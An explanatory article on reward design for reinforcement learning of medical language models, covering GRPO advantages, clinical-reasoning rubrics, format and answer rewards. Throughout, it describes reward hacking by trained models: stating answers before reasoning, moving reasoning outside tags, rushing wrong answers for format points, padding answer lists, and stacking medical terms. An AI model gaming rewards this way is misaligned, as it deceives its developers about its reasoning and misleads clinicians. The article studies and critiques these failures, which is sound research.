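# Reward design in medical reinforcement learning: when format and correctness rewards miss the quality of clinical reasoning

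## How medical models are trained with rewards, and what counts as good clinical reasoning

Medical language models are AI systems that answer medical exam questions, suggest diagnoses and draft treatment plans. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward design is the choice of the scoring rule.

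Medical models are usually trained with two rewards that a short program can compute. The model receives a format reward for putting its output in the required layout and an answer reward for giving a final answer that matches a key. Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning the model writes before its final answer, so a model can receive the full reward for an argument that a doctor would reject. This section outlines how the training algorithm works and what doctors look for when they grade each other's reasoning.

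### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The older way to specialise such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to imitate example responses. If the examples are to contain clinical reasoning, either a doctor has to write them or another model generates them and a doctor should check them.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The developer gives the model, called the policy, a prompt such as an exam question. The model responds several times, with enough randomness that the responses differ. Each complete response is a rollout, which normally consists of written reasoning (a chain of thought, or trace) followed by a final answer. A scoring rule assigns each rollout a reward, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely, and the process repeats with the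 next prompt. When a program or a reference answer supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Alternatively, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences can supply the score. RLVR is cruder and cheaper. For example, Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes math and coding problems in which a correct solution earned 1 and anything else earned 0.

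A reward of 1 means little on a question the policy always gets right. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method, trains an extra network to estimate the expected score and limits how far a single update can move the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek got rid of the extra network. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation:

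A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here R is the reward of one rollout and A is its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates and adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula, with R set to 1 for an answer equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise.

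A question from MedQA illustrates the arithmetic. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this dataset of questions from medical board exams. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium that causes syphilis). The correct answer is chlamydia.

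Suppose a policy produces four rollouts:

- One notes that white cells with a negative culture suggest an organism that routine cultures miss, connects this with the trip, and answers chlamydia.
- Another asserts that the patient has a urethral discharge, which the question never mentions, and answers chlamydia.
- Another remarks, correctly, that tuberculosis can put white cells in the urine while an ordinary culture stays negative, and answers tuberculosis.
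- Another picks syphilis without much argument.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. In GRPO with an answer reward, every token of a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes the invented discharge more likely and the true remark about tuberculosis less likely. Over thousands of questions one might hope for this to wash out, since true statements should turn up in winning rollouts more often than false ones. That is a hope about averages, and nothing in the formula guarantees it. (The same DeepSeek researchers also tried a process reward, which scores each reasoning step separately.)

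Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If only one is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 rollouts per question, so a lone correct one would get about +7.9, whether it came from insight or a lucky guess. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all rollouts score alike. Some researchers propose dropping the division, but that weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy has just begun to get right.

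### Why exam questions became the training data

This training method came to medicine from mathematics and programming. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that learned to reason at length largely through GRPO. The regularly updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the company skipped SFT for a preliminary version, R1-Zero, and used only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team started R1's training with thousands of conversational examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential".

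This approach appeals to medical researchers because nobody has to write out the reasoning, only the answers. But most clinical work has no single right answer, since two competent doctors can treat the same patient differently and both be right. Licensing exams are the exception, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out early, in *Med-RLVR*, that multiple-choice questions supply large numbers of checkable labels.

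MedQA is well suited to training with rewards. Its English portion has 12,723 questions, of which 10,178 are for training, and the common version offers four options with exactly one right answer. Many questions describe a patient in detail and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test, so they require several steps of inference. In 2020 the best method that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, though later models have scored far higher. A larger collection, MedMCQA (2022), adds about 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams across 21 subjects.

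A high exam score doesn't necessarily show clinical ability. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a frontier model's correctness on exam items only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. Exam questions also leave out much of a clinician's work, because the question's writer has already chosen which facts to report and cut the possible diagnoses to four. In the urinary case, gonorrhoea would be high on any doctor's list, but it isn't among the options.

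### What doctors look for

Clinical reasoning has no agreed definition, even among the people who teach it, but in practice they look for much the same things. They expect a short summary that turns the patient's story into a medical problem, and a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem). They also expect the findings for and against the main candidates, some attention to dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss, and a plan that fits accepted guidelines.

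The Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, turns part of this into points. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, published it in 2021 for grading the notes that trainee doctors write when they admit a patient to hospital. It runs from 0 to 10:

| Part of the note | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms or unifying concepts |
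| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Two points if the list is explicit and explicitly ranked, one if the list or its ranking is only implied |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

A summary of the man in the MedQA question as "three days of painful urination with sterile pyuria after unprotected sex" would probably earn all four summary points (sterile pyuria means white cells in the urine with a negative culture). Schaye and colleagues applied the scale to 252 notes by 30 trainees and set the threshold for high-quality reasoning at 6 points, which only 53% of the notes reached. The explanation of alternatives was the weakest part, averaging 0.49 out of 2. Three raters who scored the same 50 notes agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84.

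The raters reached that reliability while judging only whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, because they didn't have the patients' full charts. A supervisor on the ward is supposed to judge both. The scale also has no points for the treatment plan, and although its instructions mention unlikely but important diagnoses, a note can get full marks without one.

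Researchers now apply R-IDEA to AI. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), physicians graded responses to 20 teaching cases. OpenAI's o1-preview model got a perfect score in 78 of 80 gradings, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 80 for residents. But o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4 at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses at first presentation, which is arguably what matters most for safety. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted R-IDEA to the thinking traces of 17 models. An AI judge scored the traces, and the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 of the 1,008 entries.

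Premature closure is a characteristic diagnostic error in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis early and cuts short the search for alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure it directly by giving 58 medical students 12 short written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. When that finding came at the start of the case, average diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and students spent less time per word on the case (0.44 seconds against 0.49), as would be expected if they had settled on a wrong diagnosis early. The students had been told to work fast and that first impressions are often correct, which may have inflated the effect.

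Something similar seems to happen in language models. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases, stage by stage. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. The scoring was strict, since a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, almost all the models did better on the final diagnosis than on the differential, and a reward based only on the final diagnosis would not measure that gap.

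### Five properties that are easy to confuse

"Good reasoning" covers at least five things, and a response can have any of them without the others. The urinary case includes an example of each failure.

| Property | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the statements in each step true? | "*Chlamydia trachomatis* is a virus." |
| Grounding | Does the patient's record, or the cited source, support each claim? | "He has a urethral discharge." |
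| Completeness | Are the steps there that the conclusion needs? | The reasoning never considers gonorrhoea. |
| Guideline adherence | Do the conditions and actions follow a recognised guideline? | The plan treats him and ignores his partners. |
| Causal faithfulness | Did the written reasoning influence the answer? | The model would have picked chlamydia whatever it wrote. |

People most often merge accuracy and grounding. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, put them in a single domain, in which significant factual errors and plausible fabrications both score 2 out of 5. Yet the discharge could be real, since many men with chlamydia have one. The only problem is that it isn't in the record. Jiang and colleagues do make a useful distinction. They treat an undocumented finding as an unsupported claim, however plausible, but accept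 a defensible inference with suitable hedging, so "probably urethritis" would be acceptable. Their rubric is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different raters would agree on its scores.

Checking whether each sentence is true won't reveal what a model's reasoning leaves out. A measure of completeness also has to weight omissions by importance, because some matter much more than others. In an evaluation by Ismail and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues review, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones.

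Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) offer a workable definition of guideline adherence in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. They treat a guideline as a source of paths, each a sequence of conditions, decisions and actions. A path is valid if every step fits both the guideline's logic and the patient's state. A path can be valid even if its answer is wrong, and the reverse also happens. There may also be several valid paths. In their example, the British and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain take different steps but support the same advice on when to measure troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

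Unlike the other qualities, causal faithfulness cannot be established by reading the trace, however carefully. A trace may be accurate, grounded, complete and consistent with guidelines even if the model reached its answer another way. Reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, as it would be if the model relied on the discharge it made up. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention, such as deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used that step, or the remaining text may have repeated its content. Faithfulness matters to doctors because they would use the written reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

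### Proxies and reward hacking

None of the five properties is easy to measure at the scale of a training run, so developers reward a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one they care about. A correct answer to a MedQA question is a proxy for sound reasoning. An R-IDEA score is also a proxy, one step removed from the reasoning itself. Proxies often work well for observation. For example, a trainee who cites two findings against an alternative diagnosis has usually thought about that alternative.

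A proxy can fail in a different way during training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without the behaviour it was meant to encourage, and it requires no intention on the model's part. The rollout with the invented discharge is a single mistake that happened to end in the right letter. It would become reward hacking if, after many such updates, the policy habitually made up supporting findings because rollouts containing them kept scoring well. Zhang and colleagues saw a plainer form in their first medical experiments, where the policy began stating the answer at the start of its thinking section.

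## Format rewards: what a tag checker measures and how models exploit it

To earn a format reward, the policy usually has to put its reasoning between two "think" tags and its final answer between two "answer" tags. A short program checks for the tags and ignores the text between them. One of the first medical models trained this way learned several ways around even this simple check.

### Why developers reward layout

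An answer reward works only if a program can find the answer, which is one reason to require tags. If a rollout ends with "on balance chlamydia seems most likely, although gonorrhoea would fit too", a program that compares letters with a key cannot score it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, tags also make the reasoning easier to read and analyse later by separating it from the answer. The DeepSeek team constrained only this structure because they wanted to see how the reasoning would develop by itself. They gave the format and accuracy rewards equal weight.

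Medical products often need a stricter layout than an exam does. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, describe a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that suggests diagnoses, drugs and tests. They standardised its outputs so that software could score them, for example by expressing diagnoses as International Classification of Diseases codes. They first taught the model the layout through SFT on about 700 examples, then kept a format reward during reinforcement learning.

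The check is usually a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. The patterns differ in strictness. The check in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) gives 1 if the required tags are present and 0 otherwise. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) requires exactly one pair of thinking tags, with the opening tag at the start of the output.

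Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model exploited their early format rules by skipping the thinking section, putting its reasoning inside the answer tags, or guessing repeatedly. Sometimes it filled the thinking section with phrases like "thinking process here", much like the placeholder in its instructions. The researchers then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. They also required the thinking section to contain genuine reasoning, though it is unclear what pattern could check that. They described the final rules as "nearly unhackable".

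### Three responses under the Med-RLVR reward

Zhang and colleagues brought this recipe to medicine with a reward that takes three values. A response without valid tags gets −1, a wrong answer in valid tags gets 0, and a right answer in valid tags gets +1. Here is how it would score three responses to the question about the man with painful urination:

- The thinking section consists of "The answer is chlamydia", and the letter is right. The reward is +1.
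- The thinking section connects the white cells with the negative culture, weighs the trip against other explanations, and settles on tuberculosis. The reward is 0.
- The reasoning is equally careful and reaches chlamydia, but the policy forgets to close the thinking section. The reward is −1.

A supervisor on the ward would probably put the first response last. If these three rollouts formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. (Zhang and colleagues used PPO, which would give different numbers in the same order.)

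The size of the penalty also affects what the policy learns first. Suppose each question has five options and the policy has never used the tags, so it gets −1 every time. If it learns the tags and guesses at random, its average reward rises to 0.2, a gain of 1.2. Learning enough medicine to answer every question correctly would add only another 0.8.

### Six stages of training

For the Med-RLVR experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained it for ten passes through the training questions in the original version of MedQA, which has more than four options per question, and gave it no examples of reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same questions and answers with SFT.

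The two models scored about the same on MedQA's test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test that neither model had trained on, the reinforcement-learning model was about 8 percentage points more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that generalises, and suspect that the SFT model relied on shortcuts. They may be right, but the SFT model could only answer directly, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of writing something before answering. It also doesn't show that the reinforcement-learning model's written reasoning was sound.

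The researchers read the outputs as training went on and divided them into six stages:

1. The model ignores the tags and writes short, unstructured responses.
2. It adopts the tags and becomes wordy.
3. It keeps to the layout and reasons more concisely.
4. It gives away the answer within the thinking section, which becomes much shorter. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the entire reasoning is one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment.
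5. It writes step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag. For a woman with pain in the right upper abdomen, the thinking section contains only the words "Obstruction of the cystic duct".
6. It moves the reasoning back inside the tags in a shorter form, although some responses still hack the reward.

Stage 5 looks like a loophole in the validator's pattern, which apparently allowed text before the opening tag. A stricter rule like that of Taveekitworachai and colleagues would have prevented this. It is also the less serious problem, because a reader can still see the reasoning, though it is in the wrong place.

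Stage 4 is harder to fix because a response that gives away the answer in one sentence can still have perfect layout. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. When Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, the model revealed them in other wordings. They saw similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Penalising wrong answers instead of giving them zero reward slightly lowered accuracy and produced more giveaways.

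Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy drops its reasoning, even though careful reasoning to the right answer also earns +1, because the questions are multiple choice. The options are in the prompt, so a policy can often pick the right one early, and training then reinforces those rollouts. They note that nobody had reported this behaviour in mathematics or coding. The guessing that Xie and colleagues saw in logic puzzles fits the explanation quite well, because a puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers.

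The examples from stages 3 and 6 include the same question, about a 65-year-old man with chest pain, hypertension and asthma who needs another drug besides aspirin. In stage 3 the model goes through the alternatives and calls each one "not the best choice", but it never mentions the asthma, which is the obvious reason to avoid propranolol. By stage 6 it no longer discusses the alternatives, and only two sentences remain. Both responses correctly choose clopidogrel and get +1.

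### Adding penalties for the known exploits

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to repair this by subtracting a penalty for each of the two exploits:

R = 1.0 × B − 0.5 × P(answer) − 0.3 × P(structure)

B is close to the Med-RLVR reward, which gives +1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published definition does not define a score for a right answer in the wrong format, even when the reasoning is careful and correct and only a tag is missing.

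P(answer) is meant to penalize thinking sections that give away the answer. The researchers wrote a list of "leak phrases", such as "the correct answer is". A separate network converts the thinking section and each phrase into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the highest similarity between the thinking section and any leak phrase exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. P(structure) is a fixed penalty for having more than a set number of words before the opening tag.

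Suppose the bare response "The answer is chlamydia" has a similarity of 0.8 to a leak phrase. Its reward is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, while the careful response that ends in tuberculosis still gets 0. Even a perfect match with a leak phrase would only lower the bare response's reward to 0.5.

The penalty applies to wrong giveaways too, so a policy that is equally accurate with and without reasoning would earn 0.4 more per question by reasoning. On a hard question, though, three careful rollouts may fail while one giveaway happens to be right, which gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the discount, so the giveaway would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as with a reward of 1. Bin Tarek and Beheshti used an older algorithm without that division, so in their experiment the penalty would at least have made the update smaller.

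They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two datasets. The hacking rate is the share of responses that either check flags.

| Model and test | Hacking rate, no penalties | Hacking rate, with penalties | Accuracy, no penalties | Accuracy, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
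| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama, MedQA | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Qwen's improvement on MedQA is too large to be sampling noise on 200 questions. Llama did worse on the outside test, which could easily be noise, but it showed no sign of a benefit there. Llama also hacked least on both tests before fine-tuning (0.03 and 0.30).

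A bigger problem is that the hacking rate uses the same checks as the reward. A policy that learned to give away the answer in words unlike the leak phrases would appear to have stopped hacking, and Zhang and colleagues had already seen a model do roughly that. A separate test with different thresholds adds to the doubt. Without the penalties, 13% of responses had too much text before the opening tag, but at most 1% tripped the check for giveaways. With the penalties, the figures were 2% and 0%. Nearly all the improvement in that test was therefore on the check that counts words before the tag. Either giveaways were rare or the detector missed them.

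Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses, and these raters preferred the model trained with penalties. But the other model was the original Llama without any fine-tuning, so the penalties may explain little of the preference. Two AI judges also scored a sample, and their scores for reasoning quality hardly agreed.

### How much weight to give the format

Developers combine the format reward with the answer reward in very different ways. *OpenMedReason* (2026) gives one point for a thinking block, one for an answer block and two for a right answer, so format and correctness count equally. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights format and correctness 1:9. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) rewards correctness and penalizes malformed responses.

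The ratio between format and correctness rewards affects GRPO's updates only while some rollouts in a group break the layout. Once every rollout in the group has valid tags, the format points raise every reward and the group mean by the same amount, so they cancel out of the advantage. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in scale, so ratios of 1:1 and 1:9 produce identical updates.

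When the starting model is capable, the format reward is useful only briefly. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, the format reward reached its maximum early and contributed little afterwards. In *STVG-R1* (2026), a study of video understanding, the training curves barely changed without it because the starting model already handled the tags. Similarly, when Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed the format reward from their medical multiple-choice training, accuracy went from 39.34% to 39.56%.

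Format can stay important when software depends on it throughout a task. *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that calls external tools and other models. Without the format reward, its average score fell from 59.4% to 53.3% because malformed tool calls spoiled later steps. *InftyThink+* (2026) argues against a separate format reward for its own system, which feeds each output into the next prompt. A formatting error there already ends the attempt and forfeits the task reward, so a format reward would be largely redundant and might encourage superficial template matching.

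The clearest medical example of harm from format rewards is *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained an agent to answer difficult medical questions through dozens of searches. At first, the agent received format points whether or not its answer was right. It learned to rush out an answer before it ran out of space, since even a wrong one earned the points. The format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend, even though format was only a small part of the reward. Tags are easy to produce in a short exam answer, but in this longer task the agent had to finish to produce a valid response, and it could do that much more easily by giving a poor answer than by searching well.

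The developers stopped adding the format and correctness scores together and rewarded format only when the answer was correct. A correct answer earned 1.0 in the right format and 0.8 otherwise, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Correctness then rose steadily, and the format score rose with it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from small training runs, also recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness when a model exploits a reward with several parts.

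The table shows how four responses score under these schemes, assuming the answer is still readable when a thinking tag is missing, the giveaway has a leak similarity of 0.8, and the 1:9 weights add up to 1.

| Reward | Careful and right | Bare giveaway, right | Careful but wrong | Careful and right, thinking tag missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bin Tarek and Beheshti | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | undefined |
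| *OpenMedReason* | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *QuarkMedSearch* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The gate and the 1:9 weighting both handle a missing tag sensibly, but only the explicit penalty separates the first two columns. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that a model can pick the right option for the wrong medical reason.

### When the answer format changes

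A model that has learned one layout may struggle with questions in another. Patients don't supply a list of answer options, and doctors often want several ranked possibilities. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding the options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA and by 3.9% on MedXpertQA, a harder exam dataset.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested medical models on multiple-choice questions, open versions of such questions, and versions that asked for a ranked list. An AI judge decided whether the free-text answers were right. AlphaMed, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, scored 40.5% on multiple choice, 9.5% on open questions and 19.3% on lists. The team then trained its own model from the same starting point on the same questions. That model scored 39.3% on multiple choice, 46.3% on open questions and 40.1% on lists.

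So multiple-choice training doesn't have to hurt performance on the other formats. The researchers suggest AlphaMed's collapse might be explained by its training, which ran for about twice as many steps as theirs, or by the format component in their own reward. But removing the format reward or doubling the training changed little in their tests, so neither explanation has much support. A further round of training on open questions raised AlphaMed's score on that format to 38.4%, which suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge.

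Imitation could also limit a model to one answer format. After SFT on ranked lists, a model kept producing lists when the answer should have been a single letter, and it scored 10.7% on multiple choice. However, SFT on multiple-choice questions transferred well, so the training format seems to matter as much as the method. In general-purpose models, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found that SFT on several versions of each question made answers more consistent than multiple-choice training alone.

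Models can exploit new answer formats in new ways. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues rewarded open answers that contained the reference text, the model learned to put several answers in the space meant for one. When they rewarded lists that included the right answer, some models produced lists averaging more than 700 items. A doctor couldn't use either kind of output, though both passed the program that extracted the answer.

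The same experiments show that much of a gain in exam scores can come from better answer formatting. Before any medical training, the team's starting model scored 43.2% on open questions but only 13.4% on multiple choice, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test. The scorer probably couldn't read many of its answers. Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions then added 26 points on multiple choice and 3 on open questions.

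The test without a format reward showed that most of that improvement didn't need one, because a policy can't earn an answer reward until the program can find its answer. The format reward adds a marked space for reasoning before the answer, which helps anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning or build a reward that scores it. But a tag checker will accept "The answer is chlamydia" in that space as readily as a full differential diagnosis.

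## Answer rewards: how a right answer can reinforce wrong reasoning

A tag checker doesn't assess medical content, so developers rely on the answer reward to teach medicine. They hope that a model can't keep reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning fairly well. This is partly true, but how true depends on how answers are scored and how much more often sound reasoning reaches the right answer than a shortcut does.

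### What counts as a correct answer

Option letters are easy to check, and numbers are nearly as easy. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on several types of medical question. Its scorer accepts any result within a set range for calculations and requires an exact match for dates and durations.

Free-text answers are harder to score. The Med-U1 team first tried BLEU, which counts the short runs of words two texts share. In one case the reference was a full sentence stating that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta. The model answered "6:01", presumably meaning 6:1, and received a BLEU score of 0.01. The team switched to exact matching and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, and counted an answer as right if its score passed a threshold. This works better for short factual answers, but it still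 treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers.

An AI judge can recognise paraphrases. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer open questions in 13 languages and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare each response with the reference. GPT-4.1 scored responses from 0 to 1, with partial credit for reaching the right conclusion through clinically valid reasoning, even in different words. Separate rewards covered the layout and whether the response stayed in the language of the question. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54.4% of test questions correctly, against 29.6% for the model it started from. Its training also included supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the judge.

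With partial credit, a score of 0.7 might mean a sound argument with a vague conclusion or a vague argument with a sound conclusion, and the policy gets the same update either way. GRPO also magnifies small differences in score because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge gives four equally good rollouts 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the rollouts were scored only right or wrong and it were the only right one.

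### Scoring whole radiology reports

A chest X-ray report has no single right answer, so developers have often rewarded word overlap with a radiologist's report on the same image. But "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" share three of their four words, even though only the first reports a collapsed lung.

In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a model earned a high word-overlap reward for a report that contradicted itself. The report, written early in training, described "diffuse interstitial opacities" but also stated that the "lungs are clear". It then diagnosed pneumonia and heart failure, which contradicted the radiologist's report. The researchers attribute this behavior to reward hacking, in which the model stacks up medical terms whether or not they fit together.

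Their remedy, HiMed-RL, has three levels. BLEU scores the wording, a "concept-level" reward scores medical terms, and an AI judge scores accuracy, relevance and completeness against the reference. The text-based levels dominate at first, but the weight shifts steadily towards the judge. The concept level is less clinical than its name suggests, because it consists of two more text-overlap measures and a capped bonus for using terms from a medical word list. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the radiologist used the term, so "pneumothorax" earns it in either of the sentences above.

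The gains were modest. Adding the judge raised ROUGE-L on the main test set from 0.258 to 0.271, but ROUGE-L measures word overlap and was part of the reward. On X-rays from an outside dataset, the model scored 0.371 on a measure that compares medical entities, compared with 0.348 for the best of three competing models.

Other developers reward agreement on clinical facts. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual measures. CheXbert F1 checks whether two reports agree on 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart. RadGraph F1 compares the entities in the reports and the relations between them, such as an opacity and its location. An F1 score falls when a report misses a finding or adds one. GREEN uses a language model to find clinically significant errors.

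*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) combines the CheXbert and RadGraph approaches because CheXbert covers only a fixed set of observations. It also gives rarer findings extra weight. *RadHiera* (2025) adds a reward for consistency between the findings and the diagnosis, which should penalise a diagnosis that the findings don't support.

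Word overlap can still be a useful reward. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) used BLEU alone as the reward and beat earlier leading methods on clinical labels (an F1 of 0.506) and on RadGraph (0.246). They chose BLEU because it was stable and tended to move in the same direction as the clinical measures. They also used RadGraph F1 to help decide which version of the model to keep, which may have limited any drift.

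All of these measures compare one finished report with another. A model that guessed an enlarged heart because most patients in that dataset have one would earn the same credit as a model that used the image.

### One score for the reasoning and the answer

A rollout consists of reasoning r and an answer a. The policy writes the reasoning from the prompt x, then writes the answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. The probability of the whole rollout is therefore a product:

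π(r, a | x) = π(r | x) × π(a | x, r)

Training algorithms use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum. Leaving aside GRPO's limits and penalties, the update from one rollout is

A × [∇ log π(r | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, r)]

Each ∇ term is the direction to change the model's parameters to make that piece of text more likely. The advantage A depends only on the answers but multiplies both terms, so the invented urethral discharge became more likely in the earlier example with four rollouts. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which GRPO penalises the good steps before a slip as heavily as the slip itself.

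The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a credit-assignment problem, and the simplest response it lists is to rely on many samples. How well that works depends on how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer.

Suppose a policy answers questions like the one about the man with painful urination in two ways. In half its rollouts, it reasons soundly from the findings and is right 90% of the time. In the other half, it takes a shortcut, naming whichever infection exam writers usually pair with unprotected sex, and is right 50% of the time. Out of 100 rollouts, sound reasoning gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while the shortcut gives 25 of each.

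So 25 of the 70 rewarded rollouts, about 36%, are shortcuts, and each gets a positive advantage. But the shortcut also produces most of the wrong answers, which get negative advantages. The average reward is 0.9 for sound reasoning and 0.5 for the shortcut, compared with 0.7 across all rollouts. Their average advantages are therefore +0.2 and −0.2, or +0.44 and −0.44 after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.46. On average, training favours sound reasoning.

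In the table, sound reasoning is always 90% accurate, and only the shortcut's accuracy changes. The last two columns show the average push before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation.

| Shortcut accuracy | Shortcuts among rewarded rollouts | Push on sound reasoning | Push on shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | +0.425 | −0.425 |
| 50% | 36% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 47% | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
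| 95% | 51% | −0.025 | +0.025 |

When the shortcut is as accurate as sound reasoning, the push vanishes, and a slightly more accurate shortcut wins.

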